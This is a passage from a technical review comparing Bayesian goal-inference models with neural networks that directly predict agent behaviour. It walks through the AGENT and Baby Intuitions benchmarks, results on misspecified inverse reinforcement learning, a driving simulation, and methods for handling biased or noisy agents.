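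*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) makes this argument for networks trained across many tasks. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on prediction problems and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved like the Bayes-optimal solutions and had a similar computational structure. A closer example is ToMnet, which approximated the ideal formula for randomly moving agents, although those agents had no goals to infer. The mathematics identifies the best predictor, but *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that the network needs a memory, and that it is far from clear in advance whether a given design can represent the ideal predictor or whether training will find it.

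"Enough" examples can also mean a great many. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, derive an upper bound on the reward that a cloned policy loses on new tasks. One term in it is proportional to

$$\sqrt{I/m},$$

where $m$ is the number of different tasks in the training data and $I$ measures how much information about the particular task the expert uses. Halving this term takes four times as many tasks, and more demonstrations of the same tasks don't reduce it. The researchers also collected demonstrations from people playing maze games who could see only their immediate surroundings. Clones of these players did better on new mazes than clones of players who saw everything. An observer can't usually blindfold the agent, but the result suggests that a direct model will need fewer environments to learn the behaviour of agents who pay little attention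 to the details of each one. A goal model with a correct planner needs no training mazes, only enough behaviour to identify the goal.

Rare changes are a problem even within the range. If one training example in 10,000 has swapped shops, predicting 0.71 there instead of 0.49 adds only about 0.00001 to the network's average loss, so training does little to correct the error. If no example has swapped shops, the error adds nothing to the loss. The goal model can make a forecast for the swapped street without such examples, but that forecast depends on the five premises.

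## Controlled tests of the two approaches

A fair test gives both predictors the same past behaviour and the same description of the new environment. Otherwise, one may do better only because it has more information. When the shopper turned left after the swap, for example, counting shops instead of turns closed most of the gap between the tally of turns and the goal model, without any planner.

Researchers also need to list what they have built into each model. Giving a goal model a planner and rules for how things move is legitimate, and is much of the method's appeal, but if that model then predicts better, the result shows the value of the whole combination, not of inferring goals alone. Simple baselines help to separate the contributions of the parts. If most agents in a test take the nearest object, a rule that always predicts the nearest object will score well without inferring anything,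 and a more complicated model should have to beat it. Researchers should score new layouts separately from new kinds of situation, because a network trained on thousands of mazes may handle another maze but fail the first time it encounters a locked door.

Two benchmarks from 2021, both adapted from experiments on infants, meet some of these conditions. A model receives examples of an agent's behaviour and then two endings, one that fits that behaviour and one that the designers consider surprising. It passes if its prediction error is larger for the surprising ending, so guessing scores 50%. Unlike log loss, this score is the same whether the model barely favours the right ending or is almost certain of it.

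### AGENT

In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) generated 8,400 short 3D animations of a simple shape that moves among walls, ramps, platforms and gaps. They grouped the trials into four scenarios. In "goal preferences", the agent always goes to the same one of two objects, and the objects or obstacles may then change. In "action efficiency", the agent gets past an obstacle that later disappears, shrinks or gains a door. In "unobserved constraints", the agent takes a curved path behind a screen, which then falls to show whether anything was in the way. In "cost-reward trade-offs", the agent overcomes a medium obstacle for one object but only an easy obstacle for another, and at test it can choose between the two for the first time.

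The goal model, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, with a block for every obstacle and a ball for the agent and each object. It does not know the true gravity, friction or densities, so it infers them together with the agent's reward for each object and the cost of the force needed to move. A planner then finds the path $\hat\Gamma$ that an agent with those rewards and costs would take. BIPaCK scores an observed path $\Gamma$ by

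$$e^{-\beta D(\Gamma, \hat\Gamma)}, \qquad \beta = 0.2,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two paths. This does the same job as softmax rationality, since it makes large departures from the plan improbable without ruling them out.

The direct model, ToMnet-G, extends ToMnet with a graph neural network that treats the agent, objects and obstacles as linked nodes. The model learns to predict the agent's whole path in the new scene. It has no built-in account of gravity, goals or the effort actions require.

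For the main results, both models received the simulator's record of each item's type (agent, object or obstacle), bounding box and colour instead of the video. Where a screen hid part of a path, Shu and colleagues removed the screen and filled the gap with the same curve-fitting method for both models. Both models also had the same 1,920 training trials, which BIPaCK used to narrow down its physical constants and costs. The models therefore had the same information, but BIPaCK started with a physics engine, a planner and the assumption that every goal is an object.

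The table shows the share of pairs each model ranked correctly. "New type" means the researchers left one variant of a scenario out of training and tested on it, and "new scenario" means they left out the whole scenario.

| Scenario | ToMnet-G, trained types | ToMnet-G, new type | ToMnet-G, new scenario | BIPaCK, trained types | BIPaCK, new type | BIPaCK, new scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
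| Goal preferences | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Action efficiency | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Unobserved constraints | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cost-reward trade-offs | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The network was 6 points behind overall on familiar types, although it was slightly ahead on efficiency. It was 23 to 29 points behind on unfamiliar types.

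Even on familiar trial types, ToMnet-G's scores overstate how well it infers preferences. In two of the four types of goal-preference trial, the object the agent likes less is also harder to reach at test, so a rule that always predicts the easier object gets every pair right. ToMnet-G scored 1.00 on both of these types, but only 0.57 and 0.67 on the other two, where the objects are equally hard to reach and only the agent's past choices show which it prefers. Shu and colleagues conclude that the network used the obstacle as a cue instead of reasoning about preferences. The same rule may explain its score of 0.75 on trade-offs as a new scenario, which combines 0.55 on trials with equal obstacles and 0.95 on trials where the less preferred object is harder to reach.

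In one type of efficiency trial, the surprising ending shows the agent passing straight through a wall. When Shu and colleagues left this type out and trained ToMnet-G on the other efficiency trials, it ranked only 5% of the wall pairs correctly. In those other trials, the change to the obstacle usually allows a more direct route, so the network had probably learned to predict a nearly straight path. When it was trained on the other three scenarios instead, it ranked 85% of the wall pairs correctly.

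BIPaCK did worst on trials with small walls. It sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around a wall that the agent jumped over, because its estimate of the effort needed to jump was wrong. Its score on these trials fell from 0.85 to 0.75 when training left out the whole efficiency scenario. Adjusting the estimate after observing the individual agent helped to correct the error. Without this adjustment, BIPaCK's accuracy would have fallen by a further 10 to 15%.

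A "new scenario" was also less new to BIPaCK than to the network. Leaving out a scenario removed some of the data used to calibrate BIPaCK's costs, but its physics engine and planner did not come from that data. The comparison shows that these components help a great deal when the training examples lack variety, but it can't separate the benefit of inferring goals from the benefit of knowing that agents cannot walk through walls.

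### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) deliberately widens the gap between training and testing. Its agents are coloured shapes on a 10-by-10 grid seen from above. A model receives eight episodes and then evaluates a ninth.

The benchmark's 28,000 training episodes teach the necessary skills separately. In one training task, an agent finds its way past barriers to a single object. In another, it repeatedly chooses the same one of two objects, but both are right next to it, so it hardly moves. The evaluation requires both skills together, because the agent has to cross the grid to reach the object it prefers. Other evaluation tasks introduce a new agent, enclose the preferred object behind walls, or let the agent use a key to remove a barrier.

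Gandhi and colleagues trained two behaviour-cloning networks and a network that predicts the next video frame, and gave each a ToMnet-style summary of the agent's earlier episodes. All three learned the training tasks well. On the Preference task, where the two objects swap places at test, the behaviour-cloning networks scored 26% and 48%, and the video network scored 48%.

The network that scored 26% failed in the same way as the tally of the shopper's turns. It had encoded where the agent used to go, so it usually predicted that the agent would return to the old place, where the wrong object now was. The other two networks tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before.

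The networks did much better when only the walls changed. After a barrier moved or disappeared, they ranked the new efficient path above the agent's old path in 93% to 99% of pairs. They had no built-in planner, but training on thousands of agents that went around barriers in varied positions was enough for them to predict the route to a single object on a changed board. However, two of the three networks overgeneralised, predicting efficient movement even for agents that had wandered inefficiently from the start.

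On the tasks with a key, the networks relied on the rule that agents head straight for the object. Their accuracy was about 99% when there was no barrier, but only 47% to 63% when the barrier enclosed the object and the agent had to fetch the key first. In training, the barrier had enclosed the agent rather than the object.

### A Bayesian solution and later networks

In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) applied a goal model to the same tasks. For each agent, the model infers the probability of choosing each object and the agent's efficiency, which is the $\beta$ of softmax rationality. Both persist across episodes. The model considers five values of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.8. A move that wastes one unit of effort is 0.82 times as probable as the best move at the lowest value, and 0.45 times as probable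 at the highest. If an agent keeps wandering, the estimate of $\beta$ falls and the model no longer predicts that the agent will be efficient. If an object is out of reach, the model removes it from the list of goals and rescales the other probabilities.

The part that learns preferences is very simple. If an agent has chosen the same one of two objects eight times, the model's probability that it will do so again is

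$$\frac{8+1}{8+2} = 0.9,$$

which is add-one smoothing, the same rule as the tally of shops. The planner works out which object an agent is heading for and what route it should take, but distance plays no part in the choice of object unless the object is unreachable. This model would not have predicted that roadworks send the shopper to the bakery. A rule that expects the agent to head for whichever object it has visited most often should pass the Preference task too, so the networks' failure there shows that they tracked the wrong thing and says little about the value of planning.

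Two later networks narrowed the gap. Hein and Diepold built a video transformer in 2022. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) describes IRENE, which combines a graph neural network with a transformer. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. For Gandhi and colleagues' three networks, it shows only the best result on each task.

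| Task | Best original network | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object in a new place | 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Preference belongs to one agent | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Preferred object out of reach | 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient path, old path as the alternative | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficient path, alternative equally long in time | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
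| Agent known to be inefficient | 73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Key, no barrier | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Key, barrier not in the way | 78.2 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Key, barrier around the object | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The Bayesian model scores at least 94.9 on every task, with its lowest score on the efficient path after the walls change. Networks score slightly higher than it does on both tests of efficient paths and on the key task without a barrier, possibly because it converts the agents' continuous movement into steps on a grid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this conversion loses precision. No network does well on every task. IRENE improves on the hardest key task but does worse than the older networks on the two easier ones, where heading straight for the object is correct.

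IRENE's 74.9 on the second task is also puzzling. Bortoletto and colleagues take it as evidence that the network associates preferences with particular agents, yet the same network performs at chance when predicting which object a single agent prefers. A version with information only about adjacent items scored 98.2 on the second task and 49.8 on the first. Some other cue, such as the appearance of a new agent, may explain the high scores.

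Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with the Bayesian model because the Bayesian model makes strong assumptions and uses its own measure of surprise. For that measure, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined three signals (a change in the inferred goal, a change in the inferred efficiency and an improbable move). They tuned the combination on 220 artificial episodes similar to the evaluation, including some with implausible endings, which the benchmark's training set does not contain. The tuning could explain a difference of a few points, but it sets only six numbers and seems unlikely to explain the gap between 48.5 and 99.7.

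Differences in input do not explain that gap either. The original networks worked from images, while the Bayesian model read every item's position and identity from data files. IRENE, however, used the same files as the Bayesian model.

IRENE and the original networks learned only from the benchmark's own episodes, so these results don't show how a large model with broad prior training would perform. Shu and colleagues suggest that training on a wider variety of physical scenes might help ToMnet-G. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites work from 2024 that used further tasks about agents and objects and again found neural networks limited at attributing goals. Bortoletto and colleagues reported that the AGENT results were extremely difficult to reproduce and that Shu and colleagues had released no model code. They also knew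 of no other paper that had used the benchmark. As of 2024, BIPaCK's advantage had therefore not been independently checked.

### Agents that fit the planner

The designers built most trials in these benchmarks to satisfy all five premises for carrying a goal over to a new environment. Shu and colleagues moved their agents along hand-written waypoints in a different physics engine from BIPaCK's, so BIPaCK was not just recovering its own output. But the trials still met the most important assumption, that agents move efficiently to their goals, because the waypoints were written that way.

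The agents that wander in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark are a partial exception. The Bayesian model handles them because its designers included the possibility that an agent is inefficient, much as adding a habit to the hypotheses improved the forecast for the shopper. Neither benchmark has agents that plan well at first and then settle into a routine, as heavily trained rats do.

The scoring is also a problem, because the designers count it as surprising when a barrier disappears and the agent takes its old path anyway. A predictor that gave habit the right weight for real commuters would therefore lose marks. A better way to find out when a goal model predicts wrongly is to test it on agents that break the planner's assumptions, such as the altered drivers in Swamy and colleagues' simulation or gridworld agents that follow scripted routines.

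The benchmarks do support the narrower conclusion that a goal model needs few examples and handles new combinations when agents are efficient and the observer has a good map. A direct model can match it on changes covered in training, such as moved walls, but the direct models often failed when a test combined skills that had appeared only separately in training.

### Matching human judges

The correct answers in both benchmarks are the designers' answers, which people do not always share. Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate a sample of the AGENT trials. The average ratings agreed with the designers on every pair, while a single person agreed on 91%, so BIPaCK, at 96%, agrees with the designers more often than one person does. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, tested 11-month-olds on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and found that the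 infants expected agents to act towards objects. But according to Bortoletto and colleagues, the infants did not always react as expected on the task with a new agent, so a near-perfect score on that task shows agreement with the designers rather than with infants.

Some networks match adults' social judgements without a planner. *Relational Information Predicts Human Behavior and Neural Responses to Complex Social Scenes* (Qin, Malik and Isik, 2025) evaluates one of them, SocialGNN, alongside a simpler network. SocialGNN turns each video frame into a graph. Each node holds the position, velocity and size of one agent or object, and a link joins any two that touch. From the sequence of graphs, SocialGNN classifies two agents as friendly, neutral or adversarial.

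SocialGNN's developers used 500 animations in which a planner controls two shapes that each have goals. After exclusions, 308 people rated the relationship between the shapes, and the developers treated the most common rating for each video as the correct answer. SocialGNN matched these ratings better than an inverse planner did on new videos similar to those it was trained on. The inverse planner did better on 100 videos with new layouts and goals, though it used thousands of times as much computing power. The two models also explained partly different aspects of people's ratings, so people may use both visual cues and inferences about goals.

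SocialGNN had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on hundreds of human ratings, while the inverse planner had to reach its answers by simulating what goals the shapes might have. The ratings also didn't always match the shapes' real goals. People often described a pair as friendly or adversarial when the software had given both shapes neutral goals. For example, two shapes can look as if they are cooperating when each has the goal of getting the same ball to the same place. A model that identified their goals perfectly would be marked wrong on such a video because it didn't share people's mistake.

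Visual cues can predict such ratings well. The simpler network, which receives only a record of which items are touching, also predicted people's judgements of the animated shapes very well. Neither network forecasts where a shape will go next. Their success is evidence about how people perceive social scenes, but does not show whether a direct model could predict the shapes' movements after someone rearranged the walls.

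## When the assumed rationality or beliefs are wrong

Inferring an agent's goals requires assumptions about how reliably it chooses, how far ahead it plans, what it believes and what it might want. Most agents in the benchmarks fitted these assumptions because the designers built them to. With real people, at least one assumption is usually wrong. The model is then misspecified, meaning that the process producing the behaviour is not among those the model includes. How much this harms predictions depends on which assumption is wrong and what changes in the new environment.

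### Four kinds of error

Suppose the shopper turns right on 88% of mornings when the grocer is five minutes to the right and the bakery three minutes to the left. Under softmax rationality, this shows only that $\beta$ times the difference in utility is 2. If $\beta$ is really 1, he values the grocer 4 points more than the bakery, and the longer walk subtracts 2 points. An observer who assumes that $\beta$ is 0.5 will conclude that he values the grocer 6 points more. The observer will still predict his behaviour correctly on the old street, and also if the shops swap sides but the walk to each takes as long as before. But if roadworks lengthen the walk to the grocer to nine minutes, the true probability that he goes there is 0.12, while the observer predicts 0.50.

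The mistake distorts the forecast here because the observer has fixed the penalty for walking at one point per minute. If the observer also inferred that penalty, from walks of many different lengths, the inferred penalty would double along with everything else and the forecast would be correct. A wrong $\beta$ therefore can't be detected while the distances stay the same, but it makes forecasts overconfident or underconfident once they vary. With a short list of goals, too high a $\beta$ also makes the model give too much weight to slips. A step that wastes 2 points is 0.14 times as probable as the best step when $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.00005 times as probable when $\beta$ is 5.

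If an observer assumes that an agent plans further ahead than it does, nearby things can seem more valuable to the agent than they are. Suppose a reward loses half its value to a woman with every minute of delay. She values a kiosk one minute away at 4 and a café five minutes away at 10. After discounting for the delay, the kiosk is worth 2 to her and the café 0.31, so she goes to the kiosk. An observer who assumes a loss of only 2% per minute infers that she values the kiosk at least 92% as much as the café. If a branch of the café opens next to the kiosk, she will go there instead, but the observer has little reason to expect it.

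The telltale sign of this error is that the agent's preferences seem to change as a reward gets closer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the standard example. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later some of them prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. No fixed discount rate produces both choices. In a gridworld, an agent like this may set off for a large reward but stop at a small one on the way, and a goal model could easily lead to the wrong inference that the agent's goal had changed.

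False beliefs distort the inferred reward when the observer assumes that the agent knows the facts. Suppose an agent can take a certain 1 point or try for a prize worth 1.5. The attempt succeeds half the time, but the agent believes that it succeeds nine times in ten, so it tries. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the correct odds infers that the prize is worth more than 2. If the prize then becomes certain but fetching it deducts 0.75 points, the agent takes the 1 point, while the observer expects it to go for the prize. False beliefs tend to produce errors that are in the same direction and stop when the agent learns the truth, as with the shopper who had not heard about the roadworks.

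The observer can also recognise that an agent is biased but assume the wrong bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. An observer that attributes the delay to impatience might wrongly infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

But a known bias can help an observer infer what an agent's rewards are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so the observer learns nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

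The fourth kind of error is a goal or feature missing from the model. If the shopper goes to the grocer because his friend works there, a model that doesn't include friendship will attribute his visits to the grocer's food. When the friend moves to the bakery, the model will wrongly predict that the shopper still goes to the grocer. If the missing feature doesn't coincide with anything in the model, the behaviour looks like noise, and the estimate of $\beta$ falls. Unlike random noise, a missing feature produces errors that recur in the same place, such as when everyone steps around one patch of floor.

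### How large the error in the reward can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumed link between reward and behaviour is slightly wrong. Let $g$ be the rule by which the agent really turns its reward $R^*$ into a policy, and $f$ the rule the observer assumes. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward $R_h$ for which

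$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between $R_h$ and $R^*$ on a scale from 0, where the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5, so at that distance the inferred reward may give almost no information about the true one.

Their main results show that if the observer has either the discount factor or the transition rules even slightly wrong, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds for optimal agents, softmax agents and a third standard model, in any environment where actions make some difference.

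Assuming the wrong discount factor can cause errors through the same potential shaping that produced the cyclist's 8-point bonus. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a halfway point first, and its reward is changed so that it gains 980 points for reaching the halfway point and loses 1,000 for leaving it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 discounts the later penalty to 980, so the two changes cancel. If the agent's discount factor is actually 0.97, the penalty is discounted to 970, which leaves 10 points in favour of stopping halfway. Increasing the bonus and penalty in proportion can make this difference large enough to outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

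Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid to illustrate a wrong belief about the transition rules. Pressing "right" moves the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, but the observer believes that the agent always moves straight. Suppose one reward function pays 1 point for any of these moves, while another pays −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 point on the slippery grid, so they produce the same behaviour. If the agent did always move straight, pressing "right" would earn 1 point under the first function but lose 1 under the second.

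A wrong $\beta$ is harmless by this measure because it only rescales the inferred reward. The shopper's observer had prevented this rescaling by fixing the cost of a minute.

As with the cyclist's bonus, the inferred reward fits the old environment perfectly, so any error appears only when the environment changes.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of badly mismatched rewards breaks the guarantee even if nearly all other pairs are fine. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out such pairs in advance might restore it. A prior against very large bonuses would again help, as long as it does not also make the true reward improbable.

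*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion under narrower conditions. It describes the reward by parameters $\theta$ and assumes that exactly one setting fits the data best, which removes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit. Its first result is still negative. When actions are continuous, a person can differ from the assumed model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. The person and the model are almost identical by Kullback–Leibler divergence, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters exceeds half the largest possible value. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because someone would have to tailor the bias to the data.

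Their positive result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, the log-probability of each action must follow a single curved hump, so that an action which has begun to lose favour never regains it. If $c$ measures how sharply the humps curve, $\theta^*$ is the true parameter setting, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the true and assumed policies, then on average

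$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Because the error is squared in the inequality, halving its limit requires a model four times as close.

The condition can fail in ordinary environments. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid where going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound can also be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues show that a mistaken discount factor changes the policy by at most an amount proportional to the mistake, but with five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula allows a divergence of 500. In their gridworlds, the parameter lies between 1 and 4, so the squared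 error can't exceed 9 anyway.

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of wrong assumptions in three small gridworlds. A simulated agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, with a 30% chance at each step of moving in an unintended direction. They made the agent increasingly short-sighted, or made it increasingly underestimate the risk of slipping, and inferred the value of the goal with a model that had neither bias. Small differences between the agent's behaviour and the model's led to small errors in the inferred value.

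They then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers mixed more of a policy cloned from these players into the assumed model.

Each of these tests had only one unknown number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad, which left no room for bonuses that cancel. Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every transition, which puts no limit on such bonuses. A goal model with a short list of destinations is closer to the tests, while a neural network that learns a reward for every state is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. Even a small error in the reward can still lead to a bad forecast. Hong and colleagues chose not to measure performance in new environments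 because, for any disagreement between two rewards, some environment will amplify it.

### The driving simulation

Swamy and colleagues deliberately violated a goal model's assumptions and compared the model with a direct one. Their simulated road has three lanes. The robot car starts in the middle lane, and a simulated human drives behind it in the middle or left lane. Two trucks block the middle and right lanes farther on. The robot does best by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If its model of the human doesn't predict this reaction, the robot waits for the human to pass and loses time.

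The human plans five steps ahead, weighing the distance to the other car, the edges of the lane, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. The human also knows what the robot intends to do. In the first experiment, the goal model correctly assumes all of this and uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn only the weights. The direct model is a neural network that predicts the human's plan from both cars' recent movements, their current states and the robot's plan. The researchers first trained both models on a human driving alone.

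With no further data, the goal model led the robot to merge in front of the human. The model included a term for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the human would brake for a car cutting in. The direct model's data contained no examples of the human reacting to anything, so its prediction hardly depended on the robot's plan, and the robot waited.

In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, more data helped the direct model only when it came from a robot whose planning already accounted for how the human would respond. With roughly ten times as much data of this kind, the direct model reached the goal model's level, although on average the robot still let the human pass first. Recordings of the human near a robot moving at constant speed did not help, because the human reacted only mildly in them. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help either. It never tried to merge, so its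 data never showed the human making room, and nothing in that data led it to try. A method that learned the robot's driving by trial and error, without predicting the human, needed several orders of magnitude more data and never did as well.

The researchers then altered the human in eight ways, which cover much the same errors as above:

| Altered driver | What changes |
|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
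| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in the blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot angles slightly towards the lane |
| Uneven distance | Minds a car ahead or behind more than one alongside |
| Bounded controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in the blind spot |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops if a car is close behind |
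| Aggressive | Tries to get in front of the robot |

When both models were trained on the altered drivers, the goal model did better at first with all of them. Given enough data, the direct model matched it for most drivers but did not surpass it. In the transfer test, both models were trained on the original driver and then tested on the altered ones. The goal model did better with the myopic, slow, panicking, aggressive and partly sighted drivers. Both models maintained their performance with the lane-predicting and blind-spot protective drivers, who behave much like the original.

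All these comparisons used the robot's reward as the score, which is a poor measure of how well each model predicted. As with the aggressive driver, the goal model's mistakes sometimes offset the short-sightedness of the robot's planner. Some of the altered drivers were also slower, so merging in front gave the robot even more reward than before, whether or not it predicted their movements well. Swamy and colleagues say that an earlier version of the task was useless for comparing the models because almost any prediction led the robot to the right plan. They expect direct models to do better on average, given enough suitable data.

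The transfer test also changed the driver and kept the road, whereas a forecaster usually has to predict the same agent in a changed environment. The first result is the most relevant to that problem, because the driver stayed the same and the robot did something new. The goal model extrapolated from mild reactions to strong ones and the direct model did not, but the goal model's assumptions were exactly right in that experiment.

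### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

An observer who suspects that the model is wrong can trust it less without knowing what is wrong with it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this for a small drone flying near a walking person. They treat $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, not as a fixed trait. After each step, the drone updates its belief $b(\beta)$ over about ten possible values:

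$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, g, \beta)\; b_t(\beta).$$

A little smoothing between updates makes older steps count for less, so the model can recover its confidence.

For example, suppose that going straight is worth 1 point more than veering off, and that $\beta$ is either 3 or 0, with equal prior probability. After five straight steps, the forecast probability of another is 0.94. One veer lowers it to 0.82 and a second to 0.58. With $\beta$ fixed at 3, the forecast would have stayed at 0.95. The adaptive model avoids a large log loss if the person keeps veering, but it doesn't identify where she is going.

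Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying past each one. They compared the adaptive model with one fixed at a $\beta$ of 0.05, which makes very uncertain predictions, and one fixed at 10, which makes almost certain ones. When people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list, all three worked about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance. It also reached its destination sooner than the other two, both of which came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

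The method helped with a missing obstacle and a missing goal, the errors it was meant for. The evidence is limited because the two fixed values were extremes, and a moderate one might have done nearly as well. The experiments also included no direct model for comparison, and they measured distance and flying time rather than the accuracy of the predictions.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets $\beta$ vary with the state instead of with time. This suits a person who is reliable in most situations but regularly goes wrong in a few. But the new environment may contain states for which nobody has estimated $\beta$.

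### Learning the bias from data

Lowering $\beta$ treats every failure as noise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, describes how researchers can make the model itself more accurate, either by adding known biases by hand or by learning from data how the agent turns rewards into actions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried the second, replacing the planner with a neural network that can imitate value iteration but can also learn to deviate from it. Behaviour alone is not enough to tell a bias from a preference. An agent that maximises a reward acts exactly like one that minimises the opposite reward, and a planner that ignores its reward can fit any behaviour, so they needed an extra assumption. In one version, they gave the network the agent's rewards on 7,000 boards and had it infer the rewards on another 1,000. In the other,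 they gave it no rewards, started it as an imitation of an optimal planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 boards.

The experiments used 12 simulated agents: an optimal one, five biased ones (two kinds of inconsistent discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence), and a noisy copy of each. The first two columns of numbers show the share of the available reward collected by planning optimally with the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal agent's next action after the walls had moved.

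| Method | Reward, average of 12 agents | Reward, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes softmax rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, starts near optimal, then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, learns without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
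| Exact planner, learns no bias | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the network's imprecise planning outweighs the benefit. Their figures support this only for agents without noise. The exact planner recovered more reward than the learned planners for all six noiseless agents, including the biased ones. It did much worse than the learned planners for most of the noisy agents, and its average is well below that of both successful learners.

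The last column matters more for forecasting. The method with the most accurate action predictions recovered almost none of the reward. The method that was best at recovering the optimal agent's reward predicted actions barely better than guessing among the five options, which would be right 20% of the time. Its accuracy was low partly because several actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method.

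The network that learned without a near-optimal start scored 2.6% for each of the 12 agents, so its "rewards" probably had little to do with what the agents wanted. It seems to have modelled behaviour directly, by learning how agents tend to move around walls. An observer who only wants to predict the next move may therefore not need the true reward, at least on boards similar to thousands of earlier ones. However, all the agents were simulated, and it isn't feasible to observe one person on 8,000 boards.

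### Expecting mistakes to repeat

Softmax rationality treats each mistake as independent of the others. If a man takes the wrong turn at the same junction every day, a model with a known goal and a fixed $\beta$ gives that turn the same probability on the tenth day as on the first. To address this, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, put probabilities on whole policies instead of single actions. They start with a prior over the policies a person might be following and update it by Bayes' rule as they observe the person's actions.

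Suppose there are only two policies, one that turns left at the junction 95% of the time and one that turns right 95% of the time. Left is the better route, so the first policy has a prior probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12. The forecast probability of a right turn rises from 0.16 to 0.70 after one right turn and 0.93 after two. If each mistake were independent, the forecast would stay at 0.16.

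The habit hypothesis did the same for the shopper, but the observer had to think of the habit and write it down. A distribution over policies includes many such tendencies without anyone listing them. It can also represent a person who is consistently short-sighted or misinformed, as long as the prior gives the resulting policy a reasonable probability.

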